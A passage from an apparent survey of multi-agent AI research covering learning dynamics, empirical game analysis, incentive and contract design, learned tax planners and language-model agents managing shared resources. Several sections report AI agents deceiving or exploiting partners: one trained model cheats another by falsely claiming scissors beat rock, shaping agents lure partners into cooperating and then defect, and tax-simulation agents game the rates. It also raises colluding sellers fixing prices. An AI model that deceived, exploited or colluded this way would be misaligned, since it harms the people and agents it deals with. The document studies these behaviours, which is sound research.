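Skyrms shows that a repeated prisoner's dilemma can turn into a stag hunt. Suppose two agents get 3 points each per round if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. There is always a 60% chance of another round. An agent can either always defect or cooperate conditionally, which means cooperating until its partner defects and then defecting for good. On average, two conditional cooperators earn 7.5 points each, and two constant defectors earn 5 each. When the two types meet, the defector earns 7 and the conditional cooperator earns 4. Conditional cooperation therefore earns more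 than constant defection only if more than two thirds of the group already practise it. Repetition makes cooperation stable, but it does not get a group of defectors to start cooperating.

### Chance and the choice of partners

Under replicator dynamics, a group of hare hunters can never become stag hunters. But real agents make mistakes and experiment, so a group can jump from one stable state to the other. A jump from stag to hare is much more likely than the reverse. In a group of 20, about six agents must switch to hare at once to tip a group of stag hunters, while 16 must switch to stag at once to tip a group of hare hunters. If each agent has a 5% chance of trying the other option in any round, six or more will do so about once in 3,000 rounds, and 16 or more practically never. Skyrms reports that, in general, when chance variation is small, the group spends almost all its time hunting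 hare.

This forecast depends on who meets whom, though not on how the group starts. If the hunters stand in a circle and deal only with their neighbours, the group still spends most of its time hunting hare, and reaches that pattern much faster. If one central hunter deals with everybody and rarely changes strategy, the group spends about half its time hunting stag and half hunting hare. If agents can learn whom to hunt with, and do so faster than they change strategy, stag hunters find one another and do well, and the hare hunters gradually copy them. All these groups have the same payoff table, so a forecaster also needs to know the network of contacts and how quickly it changes.

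### Learning that never settles

Replicator dynamics also describes some learning agents. *Coupled Replicator Equations* derives it as a special case of reinforcement learning by several agents with perfect memory. Each agent then has its own set of equations, in which the shares are that agent's probabilities of choosing each move.

*Chaos in learning a simple two-person game* (Sato, Akiyama and Farmer, 2002) used these equations to study two learners playing rock-paper-scissors. It varied the score for a tie, with one player gaining ε and the other losing ε. For example, two broadcasters might compete for viewers who prefer sport to news, news to drama and drama to sport. If both show sport, the one with the better commentators gains a small advantage. The only equilibrium is still for both players to choose each option a third of the time.

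The learners did not reach the equilibrium from any of the starting points tested. With ε = 0, their strategies circled it in regular loops. With ε = 0.25, three of the five starting points analysed closely led to chaos, in which tiny differences grow exponentially until the paths have nothing in common. At the fastest rate measured with ε = 0.25, a difference grew a thousandfold in about 140 units of time. Regular paths lay arbitrarily close to chaotic ones, so nobody could tell in advance which kind a given start would produce. Each player's long-run average payoff was still the same as in equilibrium, so average earnings could be predicted even though a forecast of the next move would soon have failed.

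Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, asked how common such behaviour is. They generated two-player games with 50 moves each and random payoffs. Their learners gave each move a score based on how well it would have done so far, and chose high-scoring moves more often. Two features largely determined what happened:

- **Conflict.** Learning tended to settle when one player's gain was nearly always the other's loss, and to become chaotic when the two players' payoffs were unrelated.
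- **Memory.** Learners that soon forgot old results tended to settle, and those with long memories did not.

Sato and colleagues' result is consistent with this, since their players had fully opposed interests and never forgot anything. In the chaotic games, a move could be popular for a while and then almost vanish, and payoffs alternated between quiet periods and bursts of change.

Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) extended the analysis to larger groups in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*. As the number of players grows, the range of conditions in which learning reliably settles at a single point shrinks towards nothing. They had to rely on approximate mathematics because a game with ten players and ten moves each has a hundred billion payoffs. When players' interests are aligned and their memories are long, the usual result is many stable points, as in the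 stag hunt, rather than chaos.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The payoffs are random and never change, whereas real markets and games have structure that may make them easier to learn. The players have many moves, know what each would have earned, and adjust in small steps without modelling how their opponents learn. Chaos doesn't require many moves, however, since *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) found it with only two per player. The results show that it is unsafe to assume learning agents will reach equilibrium, but none of the models contains a neural network, so the results don't show that any particular group of AI agents will be chaotic.

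Chaos can also affect agents that want compatible things, if they learn too fast. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, proved this for a large population choosing between two routes that slow down as more agents use them. Suppose the routes are equally fast when 60% take the first, and today 65% do. Under their learning rule, a population with a learning rate of 5 moves to 59% the next day. With a rate of 20, it overshoots to 41% the next day, then goes to 97% and then 2%. When the routes differ, as they do here, fast enough learning always ends in chaos. The share on the first route, averaged over time, still converges to 60%, but everyone's journeys take longer on average than if the share stayed at 60%.

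Experiments with people give the dynamic theories some support. *An experimental investigation of evolutionary dynamics in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* had groups of 12 play 100 rounds with different prizes for winning. The equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time whatever the prize, so it gives no reason to expect the prize to make a difference. Evolutionary dynamics predicts that groups will stray further from an even split when a win pays barely more than a tie, and they did. Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, found that groups kept cycling, which also contradicts the equilibrium prediction. In both cases, the dynamic theories predicted the overall pattern of play in a game whose three moves everybody knows.

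### Estimating payoffs from simulated play

Empirical game-theoretic analysis runs the agents to estimate payoff tables that nobody can write down directly, such as those for a simulated town or an online market. Researchers choose a few strategies, simulate every combination many times, average the payoffs, and look for equilibria in the table.

*Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) illustrates this with three bidders in a series of three auctions. Each bidder offers a fixed fraction of what the next item is worth to it. The paper simulates each combination of fractions 10,000 times. The table shows one bidder's average profit when the other two use the same fraction as each other.

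| This bidder offers | Others offer 0.3 | Others offer 0.5 | Others offer 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.3** | 51.5 | 36.9 | 28.0 |
| **0.5** | 44.2 | 36.8 | 29.9 |
| **0.7** | 28.9 | 25.6 | 22.0 |

If all three offer 0.3, none can gain by switching, and no other combination has this property. But when all three offer 0.5, switching to 0.3 gains only 0.1, so a small sampling error could change which combinations count as equilibria.

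The survey includes one small test of prediction. Wellman and colleagues estimated what a bidder offering 0.4 would earn against two offering 0.3 by taking the midpoint of the profits for 0.3 and 0.5, which is 47.9. Simulation gave 50.5. An error of 5% is good for such a crude method, but the estimate was possible only because 0.4 lies between strategies already in the table. The same method can't estimate the profit from a kind of bidding that nobody has thought of.

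Adding strategies to the table does not necessarily make the forecast more accurate. In one example with four strategies, a player could gain up to 3 by switching from the predicted equilibrium to another strategy in the full game when the table includes one strategy, 4 when it includes two, and 5 when it includes three. The possible gain falls to zero only when the table includes all four. Policy-space response oracles, the training method described earlier, automates the search for missing strategies but cannot guarantee progress at each step.

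The number of possible strategy combinations is another obstacle. Three interchangeable agents with three strategies have ten distinct combinations, but 100 agents with ten strategies have about four trillion, so researchers must simulate a sample and estimate the rest.

The method has been better at explaining behaviour than at forecasting it. Wellman and colleagues describe how it helped explain, after the event, why a 2003 tournament of trading programs suffered bouts of ruinous price cutting. *Game of Phones* (2026) applies the method to language models that play a phone scammer and a "baiter" who tries to counter the scam. It builds the payoff table from their simulated conversations and uses the equilibrium as a benchmark for how well each model plays. This comparison can show that an agent plays badly, but it does not predict how the agent will play.

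### Testing agents with strangers

A group's behaviour can change when new members arrive, so another approach is to test agents with partners they have not met. Melting Pot, which Leibo, Dueñez-Guzmán and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2021, does this for agents trained by reinforcement learning. Researchers train a population in a simulated world, then place some of its members among background agents that someone else trained. In a game about keeping a river clean, the background agents may be free riders, or may clean only if others do. The score is the average reward of the agents under test. The first version had more than 80 such scenarios, and it exposed weaknesses that were not apparent from the agents' training rewards.

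Concordia, a software library from 2023, supports similar tests with language model agents. The agents describe in words what they try to do, and a "game master", usually also a language model, decides what happens. In a 2024 contest, entrants built agents that had to cooperate with strangers in negotiations and shared projects. The organisers reported that the agents fell well short of cooperating reliably in new situations, especially where they had to persuade others or enforce a norm.

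Tests with unfamiliar partners predict an agent's behaviour in new groups better than scores with familiar partners do, because they vary who the agent interacts with. But they cover only the partners that the testers supplied, and a high average can hide one disastrous pairing. Researchers mainly use the published scores to compare agents and training methods. To show that the scores also forecast behaviour, they would have to show that agents with higher scores behave better in later groups outside the test.

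### Information that only the group holds

A different kind of measurement asks whether the agents form a group at all. Riedl looks for synergy, which is information that several agents provide together but none provides alone. Suppose two agents each switch a lamp on or off at random, and a bell rings in the next round if exactly one lamp is on. Knowing the state of one lamp says nothing about the bell, but knowing both settles it. One of Riedl's tests compares how well the state of the whole group predicts its own future with how well the members predict it separately:

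S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. V describes the group, and Xₖ is the behaviour of agent k. If the group's state is whether the lamps differ, and the bell's result becomes that state in the next round, S is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. But if two agents always make the same choice and repeat it, each predicts the group perfectly, and S is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. A perfectly coordinated group can therefore have a negative score when its members duplicate one another.

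Riedl applied the tests to groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. Each agent named a number, and the sum had to match a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten respond the same way, the total swings back and forth, so they need to respond differently from one another. Some groups received plain instructions. In others, each agent had a personality, and in a third set, the agents had personalities and were also told to think about what the others might do.

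When results from 600 groups were pooled, the evidence for synergy was strong in all three conditions. But only about 3.5% of the groups passed the usual significance test individually, no more than chance would produce, so this version of the test could not show whether any particular group had synergy. The extra instruction made the groups' behaviour more stable and their members' roles more distinct, but it did not significantly change how often they succeeded. Synergy and duplicated information predicted success only in combination, which fits the idea that a team needs both a shared aim and different contributions.

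Riedl found this statistical association within one task, after the games had finished, and did not use it to make predictions about new groups. The paper lists the single task as a limitation. Four other models gave broadly similar results, except that the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly failed to stop swinging.

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) goes further and proposes that a system's behaviour should count as emergent only if it carries synergistic information about the outcome. This would make claims of emergence testable, but researchers disagree about how to calculate synergy, and the full calculation becomes impractical with six or more agents. The criterion also fits some cases poorly. In a naming game, for example, agents can settle on a shared name through interaction, but once they all always give that name, nothing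 varies and there is no information to measure.

### Surprise as a goal

Some researchers want systems that nobody can fully predict. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman argued in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) that there is a trade-off between control and creativity in open-ended search, which keeps producing new things without a fixed end. Such search is valuable because it finds things its designers would not have thought of. Some of these surprises can be harmful, and tight limits reduce the useful discoveries along with the harmful ones.

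*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) makes unpredictability part of the definition of open-endedness. A system is open-ended if what it produces is both novel and learnable to an observer trying to predict it. It is novel if predictions made at any given time get worse for products further in the future, and learnable if the observer predicts better after seeing more of the history. Random noise is not learnable, because seeing more of it does not improve the predictions.

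By this definition, nobody can forecast an open-ended system indefinitely, but an observer who keeps watching can keep improving the forecast. This is compatible with the more optimistic view that groups can be monitored and forecast well enough for the forecasts to be useful. Sanders and colleagues compare their aim to fluid dynamics, where engineers can estimate from a few quantities whether a flow will be turbulent without predicting the path of each eddy. Galla and Farmer say their results make it possible to predict the type of learning dynamics before play begins. Akkil and colleagues argue that early warning from a short record is a realistic goal because their simulated towns diverged within a week.

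The optimists have the better case on whether a group will settle, what it will earn on average, and which of several known outcomes it is approaching. Their case is weaker on inventions, because a payoff table lists only strategies that somebody has already found. OpenAI's researchers could not have used one to predict box surfing.

Average results can also be the wrong thing to forecast when the danger is a rare failure. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) divides such failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The factors it identifies include unstable dynamics and "emergent agency", in which a group has goals or abilities that its members lack. It warns that developers mostly test AI systems in isolation, although these systems will increasingly interact.

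Akkil and colleagues' proposal would be easy to test. Forecasters could read the first three days of records from new towns, write down which towns will collapse and when, and later check their predictions against the outcomes. They should have to beat a simple baseline that predicts each new town will end like the last one that ran on the same model.

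## Steering agents by changing their incentives

A payoff table that shows which outcomes are stable also shows what to change to make a better outcome stable. Suppose two agents earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. Defecting is the best response to either choice, so both end up with 1. Now add a rule that a lone defector must pay the other agent an amount t:

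| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | t, 5 − t |
| **Defect** | 5 − t, t | 1, 1 |

If the partner cooperates, cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 5 − t, so cooperating is better when t > 2. If the partner defects, cooperating earns t and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better when t > 1. When t exceeds 2, cooperating is therefore better whatever the partner does, and no transfer takes place because both players cooperate.

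With a payment of 1.5, each agent does best by doing the opposite of its partner, so one exploits the other. Who receives the payment also matters. If no one received it, an agent facing a defector would still earn 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, and mutual defection would remain an equilibrium.

The designer must know how much an agent gains by defecting to set t, and must be able to identify defectors and collect the payment. If the designer catches only half of all lone defectors, the expected payment is t/2, so t must exceed 4. In the marketplace that *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* studies, the platform cannot see whether a seller lied and has only noisy, biased complaints as evidence. The sellers are language models that react to the wording of their prompts, so they may not respond to a penalty as a rational player would.

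Mechanism design is the branch of economics that starts with a desired outcome and looks for rules under which self-interested players will bring it about. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews attempts to use neural networks to find such rules for auctions and taxes. Rules that work in theory are not enough when the players are learning agents, because the agents must also discover by trial and error that cooperating benefits them.

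### Agents that dislike inequality

A designer can leave the game alone and change what the agents want. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted a formula that economists had used to explain human behaviour. In a group of N agents, agent i values an outcome at

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

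where rᵢ is its own reward and the sums run over every other agent j. The α term lowers the agent's reward when others earn more than it does, and the β term lowers it when others earn less. Hughes and colleagues loosely call these envy and guilt.

In the opening game, a lone defector earns 5 more than its partner, so it values the result at 5 − 5β. If β is above 0.4, this is less than the 3 it would get by cooperating, and cooperation becomes the best response to cooperation. Defection is still the best response to defection, so guilt turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

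In longer games, agents earn rewards at different times, so the researchers had each agent compare running totals in which rewards count for less as they get older. They tested groups of five in two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if agents remove waste from the water supply, which earns them no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby. Agents in both games could fine one another, which reduced the reward of the agent imposing the fine by 1 and that of its target by 50.

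Ordinary learners did badly in both Cleanup and Harvest. In Cleanup, guilt solved the problem, with two of the five agents regularly clearing large amounts of waste. Envy didn't help. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but a single envious agent could protect the apples by fining those who took too many. This is the punishment experiment mentioned earlier.

The extra reward terms work partly by giving agents earlier feedback. Overharvesting brings apples now and a shortage much later, and learning algorithms have trouble connecting the two. The envy and guilt terms change agents' rewards as soon as one agent earns more than the others. When Hughes and colleagues delayed these signals, the benefit disappeared.

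Both remedies had drawbacks. Fines in Harvest used up much of what the group gained. Agents with guilt were easy to exploit, so guilt worked only when most of the group had it.

Language models trained to care about the group have the same weakness. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, had pairs of models divide ten coins in each of several rounds. Each coin is worth 10 to one player and 1 to the other. Neither knows at first which player it is, so they exchange messages before making their demands. If both demand everything, they get five coins each, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, or 27.5 on average. If they always give all the coins to the player who values them more, they average 50.

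Models that trained on their own rewards became greedy and earned 27.5. Models that trained on the pair's total reward earned 49.9 with each other. But in mixed pairs, the cooperative models earned 17.5 and the greedy ones 50.6.

Language models may react to unfairness even without such training. *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025) reports that unequal policies substantially reduced helpful behaviour among language model agents, and that the effect spread from agent to agent. This reaction is closer to resentment of an unfair rule than to a motive for cooperating. A designer who ignores it could set up incentives that reduce the behaviour they reward.

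### Agents that pay one another

Agents can also learn to change one another's incentives. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game called Escape Room. An agent gets 10 points for leaving through a door, but the door opens only while another agent pulls a lever, and the agent pulling it loses 1 point. Neither has a reason to pull the lever. If the agent at the door gives the other 2 points for pulling it, both gain.

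Simply adding a "give reward" action to ordinary reinforcement learning seldom works well. The gift costs something now, while its benefit appears only after the recipient has learned from it, which may take many games. Yang and colleagues therefore gave each agent a second network that decides what to pay the others, and trained it as follows:

1. The agents play a game and give one another rewards.
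2. Each agent updates its policy, using its own rewards plus the gifts it received.
3. The agents play again with the updated policies.
4. Each giver adjusts its payments according to how well it did in the second game, minus the cost of its gifts.

Two such agents earned close to the maximum total of 9 in Escape Room. Agents with an ordinary give-reward action sometimes succeeded, but their results varied widely between runs. In a two-agent version of Cleanup, one agent specialised in cleaning while the other picked nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Their total was close to that of agents under central control. The picker later began rewarding cleaning attempts that missed the waste, probably because its partner no longer made that mistake.

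An agent can also use this ability to exploit others. When Yang and colleagues paired one of their agents with an ordinary learner in a prisoner's dilemma, the agent rewarded the learner for cooperating and then defected. The pair's total reward was about −3, compared with −2 when both cooperate. Recipients could not refuse these rewards.

### Agents that shape how others learn

An agent can influence another's learning without paying it, through its ordinary moves. This is called opponent shaping. The best-known early method, from 2018, learned tit-for-tat in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but it requires too much computation for language models. Piche and colleagues adapted a cheaper one, Advantage Alignment. Its central quantity is an action's advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than expected. Ordinary training reinforces an action in proportion to the agent's own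 advantage, A. Advantage Alignment uses

Aₜ + βγBₜ × (γAₜ₋₁ + γ²Aₜ₋₂ + …)

where B is the partner's advantage, γ is the usual discount and β here sets the strength of the added term. The bracket measures how well things have recently gone for the agent. Suppose it equals 2, βγ is 0.5, and cooperating has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 3 for its partner. The total is −1 + 0.5 × 3 × 2 = 2, so training makes cooperation more likely. If the bracket is −2, the total is −4 and training makes it less likely. The agent learns to help partners when things have gone well and to withhold help when they have not.

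In the coin game, Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters earned 41.6 on average with each other after this training. Against greedy models they earned 26.2 to the greedy models' 30.0, so they lost far less than the models trained on the pair's total. The researchers then froze one of these models and trained a new, selfish model against it. The new model learned to cooperate because no other strategy earned more. A new model trained against the much larger GPT-OSS-120B learned to cheat it, sometimes by insisting that scissors beat rock in the rock-paper-scissors hand that decided who valued the coins more.

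This is good evidence that opponent shaping can work with language models, but the method is not yet reliable. The agents still ended up greedy in two of the eight training runs. All three runs using the same settings with another model family, Olmo 3, broke down and produced garbled text. Training also requires access to the partner's rewards, which a competitor would be unlikely to share.

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, show that outcomes depend heavily on the shaper's goal. They used two copies of a small Gemma model. One updated its policy after every 20 rounds, while the other, the shaper, updated only after it had seen its partner update five times. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners earned 1 each per round, but the shaper earned 3.96 and its partner 0.10. The shaper cooperated at first, which taught its partner to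 cooperate, and then gradually stopped.

When the researchers changed the shaper's payoffs so that mutual cooperation was its best result, the partner learned to cooperate and earned 2.86. When they instead rewarded the shaper for the sum of both payoffs, the equilibrium shifted to the shaper cooperating and its partner defecting. A designer who wants both sides to cooperate therefore has to reward mutual cooperation rather than the total payoff.

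### Contracts between agents

Unlike gifts and shaping, a contract commits agents in advance to transferring rewards. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), one agent proposes a rule for these transfers, such as from a lone defector to its partner, and any other agent can veto it. If everyone accepts, the software makes the transfers automatically, but the agents remain free to choose their actions.

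Selfish agents have a reason to sign a contract because, in the opening game, each expects a reward of 1 without a contract and 3 under one that sets a payment of 2.5. More generally, Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if agents can see the whole state of the game and a wide enough range of contracts is available, every subgame-perfect equilibrium produces the highest possible total reward. In such an equilibrium, each agent's strategy is a best response at every point in the game, which rules out threats that an agent would not carry out.

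The proof also shows that the proposer can take almost all of the others' gain by charging a signing fee. In the opening game, it could charge just under 2, which would give it almost 5 and leave its partner with slightly more than the 1 the partner would earn without a contract. Limiting the fee would make the result fairer but may reduce the total payoff. The guarantee fails if more than one agent can propose contracts, and the contract needs enough information to identify any agent that breaks the agreement.

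Learning to use contracts was harder than the theorem suggests. Ordinary training worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did poorly in Cleanup with four or eight agents. An agent cannot judge a contract until it knows how all the agents would behave under it, and early in training they all behave badly. The researchers therefore first trained agents to play under randomly chosen contracts, then froze those policies and trained the agents to propose and accept contracts. In Cleanup, agents trained this way did at least as well as agents under central control. But people had designed the available contracts, and the agents chose only the size of the payment.

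### Language models that write their own contracts

Language models can write their own contracts. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, each told to maximise its own points, in four social dilemmas such as the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. Each model in a group proposed a contract, the group voted for one, and each model decided whether to accept it before playing.

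The researchers compared contracts with other ways to support cooperation. One was a mediator, a program that players can let choose their move. It might cooperate on everyone's behalf if all players use it, and defect otherwise. The table shows the average result on a scale from 0% (everyone defects) to 100% (everyone cooperates). The last column shows the results of a simulation in which successful models became more common.

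| Arrangement | Starting mix of models | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| New partners, with their recent records | 32% | Not measured |
| New partners, with records of their earlier partners too | 23% | Not measured |

Without contracts, mediators or repeated play, the newer models defected almost every time. Only the older GPT-4o often cooperated, and it became rarer as more successful models spread. With these arrangements, competition between models increased cooperation instead of reducing it. This is encouraging for designers, since companies will probably keep choosing models that earn more.

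In theory, all these arrangements can sustain full cooperation, though the guarantee is weaker when players see only their partners' own records. The theory does not show how well real models will use them. Contracts worked best partly because a good contract, once in force, made the right move easy to see. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection, whatever the other players did.

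Tewolde and colleagues found unequal results that the averages did not show. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114% of the fully cooperative payoff. It could exceed 100% because contracts move payoffs between players. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers describe as sometimes "overly nice", earned 56%. In a stag hunt, where players need only coordinate, GPT-4o and a small Qwen model solved the problem with every arrangement except contracts, perhaps because the extra steps confused them.

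The models' explanations for their choices mostly concerned their own payoffs and hardly ever mentioned inequality. Contracts therefore do not depend on a model's sense of fairness, but they also do not protect people outside the agreement. For example, two sellers could use the same procedure to fix a price.

### A planner that learns to set taxes

In the work discussed so far, agents change one another's incentives. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) instead uses a separate planner, which sets taxes and learns from the results. Four or ten agents gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for money. Each simulation lasts ten tax years, and the planner sets a tax rate for every income bracket at the start of each year. The software divides the revenue equally among the agents.

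The agents learn to maximise their after-tax income minus a penalty for the labour they do. The planner learns to maximise social welfare, measured either as equality multiplied by productivity or as an average of the agents' well-being that gives more weight to those with lower incomes.

The researchers first tested the method in a simple economy for which the economist Emmanuel Saez had derived the best tax rates, and the planner found nearly the same rates. In the full simulation with four agents, its taxes scored 12% higher than Saez's formula on equality times productivity and 8% higher on the other measure. With ten agents, the gains were 8.6% and 2%.

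The formula did worse there because it assumes that one agent's response to taxes does not affect the others. In the simulation, skilled builders bought materials from less skilled gatherers. When the planner raised taxes on the builders' high incomes, they bought less, and the gatherers earned less even though they never reached that tax bracket.

High-earning agents also learned to reduce their tax by shifting income between years. This worked because the planner often set high rates on middle incomes and lower rates above them. Suppose the rate is 50% on income between 40 and 160 coins and 10% on the rest. An agent that earns 160 every year pays 4 + 60 = 64 each year, or 128 over two years. If it earns 40 one year and 280 the next, it pays 4 and then 4 + 60 + 12 = 76, or 80 in total. High earners did not do this under a version of the US federal tax, whose rates rise with income.

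The planner's taxes still outperformed the others, because it had trained with agents that were looking for such tricks. But its training covered only tricks that the simulation allowed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the ranking of all the taxes holds only if agents cannot respond in ways the model leaves out. These agents could not hide income or move abroad, as people can.

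An earlier paper on the same project, *The AI Economist* (2020), reports tests in simulation and with human participants. In simulation, the learned tax improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 16%. With human participants, the trade-off was about the same as under Saez's formula, although the measure that favours people on low incomes was higher. *LLM Economist* (2025) extends mechanism design to large simulated populations of language model agents. These may resemble taxpayers more closely than agents trained from scratch do, but their sensitivity to prompts adds another source of error.

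### A rule that people voted for

Someone has to choose the planner's goal, and which policy looks best can depend on that choice. In Zheng and colleagues' simulation, Saez's formula always beat the US federal tax on the measure weighted towards low incomes, but often did worse on equality times productivity. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a planner to win votes, so that they didn't have to choose a measure of welfare themselves.

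Four people played ten rounds of a variant of the public goods game described earlier, again with a pot that grew by a factor of 1.6. One started each round with 10 coins, and the other three had 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 each. A rule decided how to share the pot. Suppose the richest player gives 5 of 10 coins and the others give both of their 2. The pot grows from 11 to 17.6 coins, and three standard rules divide it as follows:

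| Pot shared | Richest player gets | Each other player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins given | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the share of their own coins given | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Equal sharing encourages free riding. If players are paid in proportion to the coins they give, they have a reason to contribute, but the initial inequality remains. The last rule favours poorer players, but the richest player in this example gives 5 coins and gets back 2.5, so it may stop giving.

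Because training the planner on live human games would have taken too long, the researchers recorded people playing, trained neural networks to imitate how they played and voted, and trained the planner to win those networks' votes. They then tested the planner's rule on new people and used the results to improve the networks. In the final tests, each group played under two rules and voted on which to use for another round.

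The learned rule won 66.2% of votes against equal sharing, 60.8% against paying players according to how many coins they gave, and 54.5% against paying them according to the share of their own coins they gave. It resembled the last of these but returned almost nothing to players who gave less than about half their coins, so it reduced inequality and punished free riders. It also won 63.3% of votes against people the researchers had trained and paid to win votes in the same way.

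Majority voting could have produced a rule that let three poorer players take everything from the richest. A second planner, trained with simulated players that only maximised their own earnings, learned a similar rule. It paid mainly the poorer players, and real people in the richest position soon stopped contributing, which left everyone with less. The planner trained on human behaviour won 57.2% of votes against it. Being able to withhold coins protected the richest player in this game, and a minority without that power might do worse. When all players started with the same number of coins, the two planners' rules did about equally well.

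The result is strong evidence that a model of the people affected can matter as much as the learning method. But it comes from one small game, and under the most unequal starting conditions the learned rule did not reliably beat the best standard one. Koster and colleagues' players also did not retrain between rounds, so a model of their behaviour stayed useful for longer than a model of AI agents might.

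### Training two levels at once

When the planner and the agents learn together, each keeps changing the other's task. If the planner raises a tax, work that used to pay may no longer do so. Output falls while the agents adjust, and the planner may cut the tax again before it can learn the higher rate's eventual effect. Early in training, tax and labour costs may also be so high for unskilled agents that they stop working and never learn to build.

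Zheng and colleagues made training more stable by introducing labour costs gradually, then taxes, with tax rates set almost at random at first. By the time the planner began to learn, the agents had already learned to respond to many different rates. The researchers also kept both the agents and the planner experimenting for the rest of training, so that neither could settle too early on a strategy that suited the other's temporary behaviour.

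Christoffersen and colleagues later used a similar solution, training agents under random contracts before letting them choose one. In both cases, the agents first learned to respond to many possible rules, so whoever chose between the rules had more reliable information about each one. This takes extra training, and it works only if the designer can keep the agents in a simulation until they are ready. A company that changes the incentives of agents already in use would have to measure their response while other companies retrained or replaced them.

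## Steering agents by rules, voting and enforcement

In most of the experiments on incentives, the software identified and penalized rule-breakers automatically and without error. Real groups have to do this themselves. An institution therefore combines an incentive with a public rule, a way to change the rule, a way to detect breaches and someone who acts on them. In the fishing village, the catch limit, the vote and the warden provided these. The vote matters as much as the warden because a limit that nobody can change may be far too high after a bad year for fish.

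The usual standard of comparison comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom compared fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that their users had managed themselves, some of them for centuries, with others that had failed. The lasting ones tended to share several features:

- Everyone knew who had the right to use the resource.
- Most people who had to follow a rule could take part in changing it.
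- The monitors were users themselves or answered to the users.
- A first offence brought a small penalty, and repeated offences brought larger ones.
- Users had a quick and cheap way to settle disputes.

### A fishery run by language models

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language model agents could manage a shared resource. In its simulation, GovSim, five copies of one model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The catches then become public, the agents talk, and the remaining stock doubles, up to 100 tons. If fewer than five tons are left, the stock collapses permanently.

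The agents can take 50 tons of fish a month indefinitely, or 10 each. If each takes 12, 40 tons remain and grow back to 80. The same catch the next month leaves 20, which grow back to 40, and in the third month the agents can empty the lake.

Two other versions applied the same arithmetic to a pasture and a polluted river. Each model played each version five times, and a run succeeded if the resource lasted 12 months. GPT-4o succeeded in 53% of runs, Claude 3 Opus in 47%, GPT-4 Turbo in 40%, a Qwen model with 110 billion parameters in 20% and GPT-4 in 7%. Most of the other models exhausted the resource within two months.

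When the researchers stopped the four most successful models from conversing, overuse rose by about 22%. In most conversations the agents agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable one. But they could not fine offenders, and an automatic classifier labelled only 1% of their remarks as excuses or punishment. GovSim therefore tests a public rule and open monitoring without real enforcement. The lack of enforcement mattered when a newcomer with purely selfish instructions joined four GPT-4o agents after three months. The success rate fell from 53% to 33%, although in some runs the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

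Piatti and colleagues also tried a form of moral reasoning based on the question "What if everybody does that?" They added a sentence to each agent's memory stating that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. On average, the resource then lasted four months longer. The sentence also gave the agents the sustainable limit, which many models could not work out. When the researchers asked models to choose a catch on their own, even the best chose a sustainable one only about 30% of the time. The improvement may therefore owe as much to being given the limit as to the moral reasoning.

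These models date from 2023 and 2024. Newer models do not reliably protect a shared resource either, whether in the large groups that Willis and colleagues simulated or in Minecraft, where the agents ran on GPT-6.1 Sol. Neither experiment used GovSim's rules, and selfish instructions had spread among the users in Willis and colleagues' simulations, so comparing these results with GovSim's does not measure progress since 2024. The Minecraft agents did go further than the GovSim agents by creating an institution after the shortage began.

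### Choosing a group with sanctions

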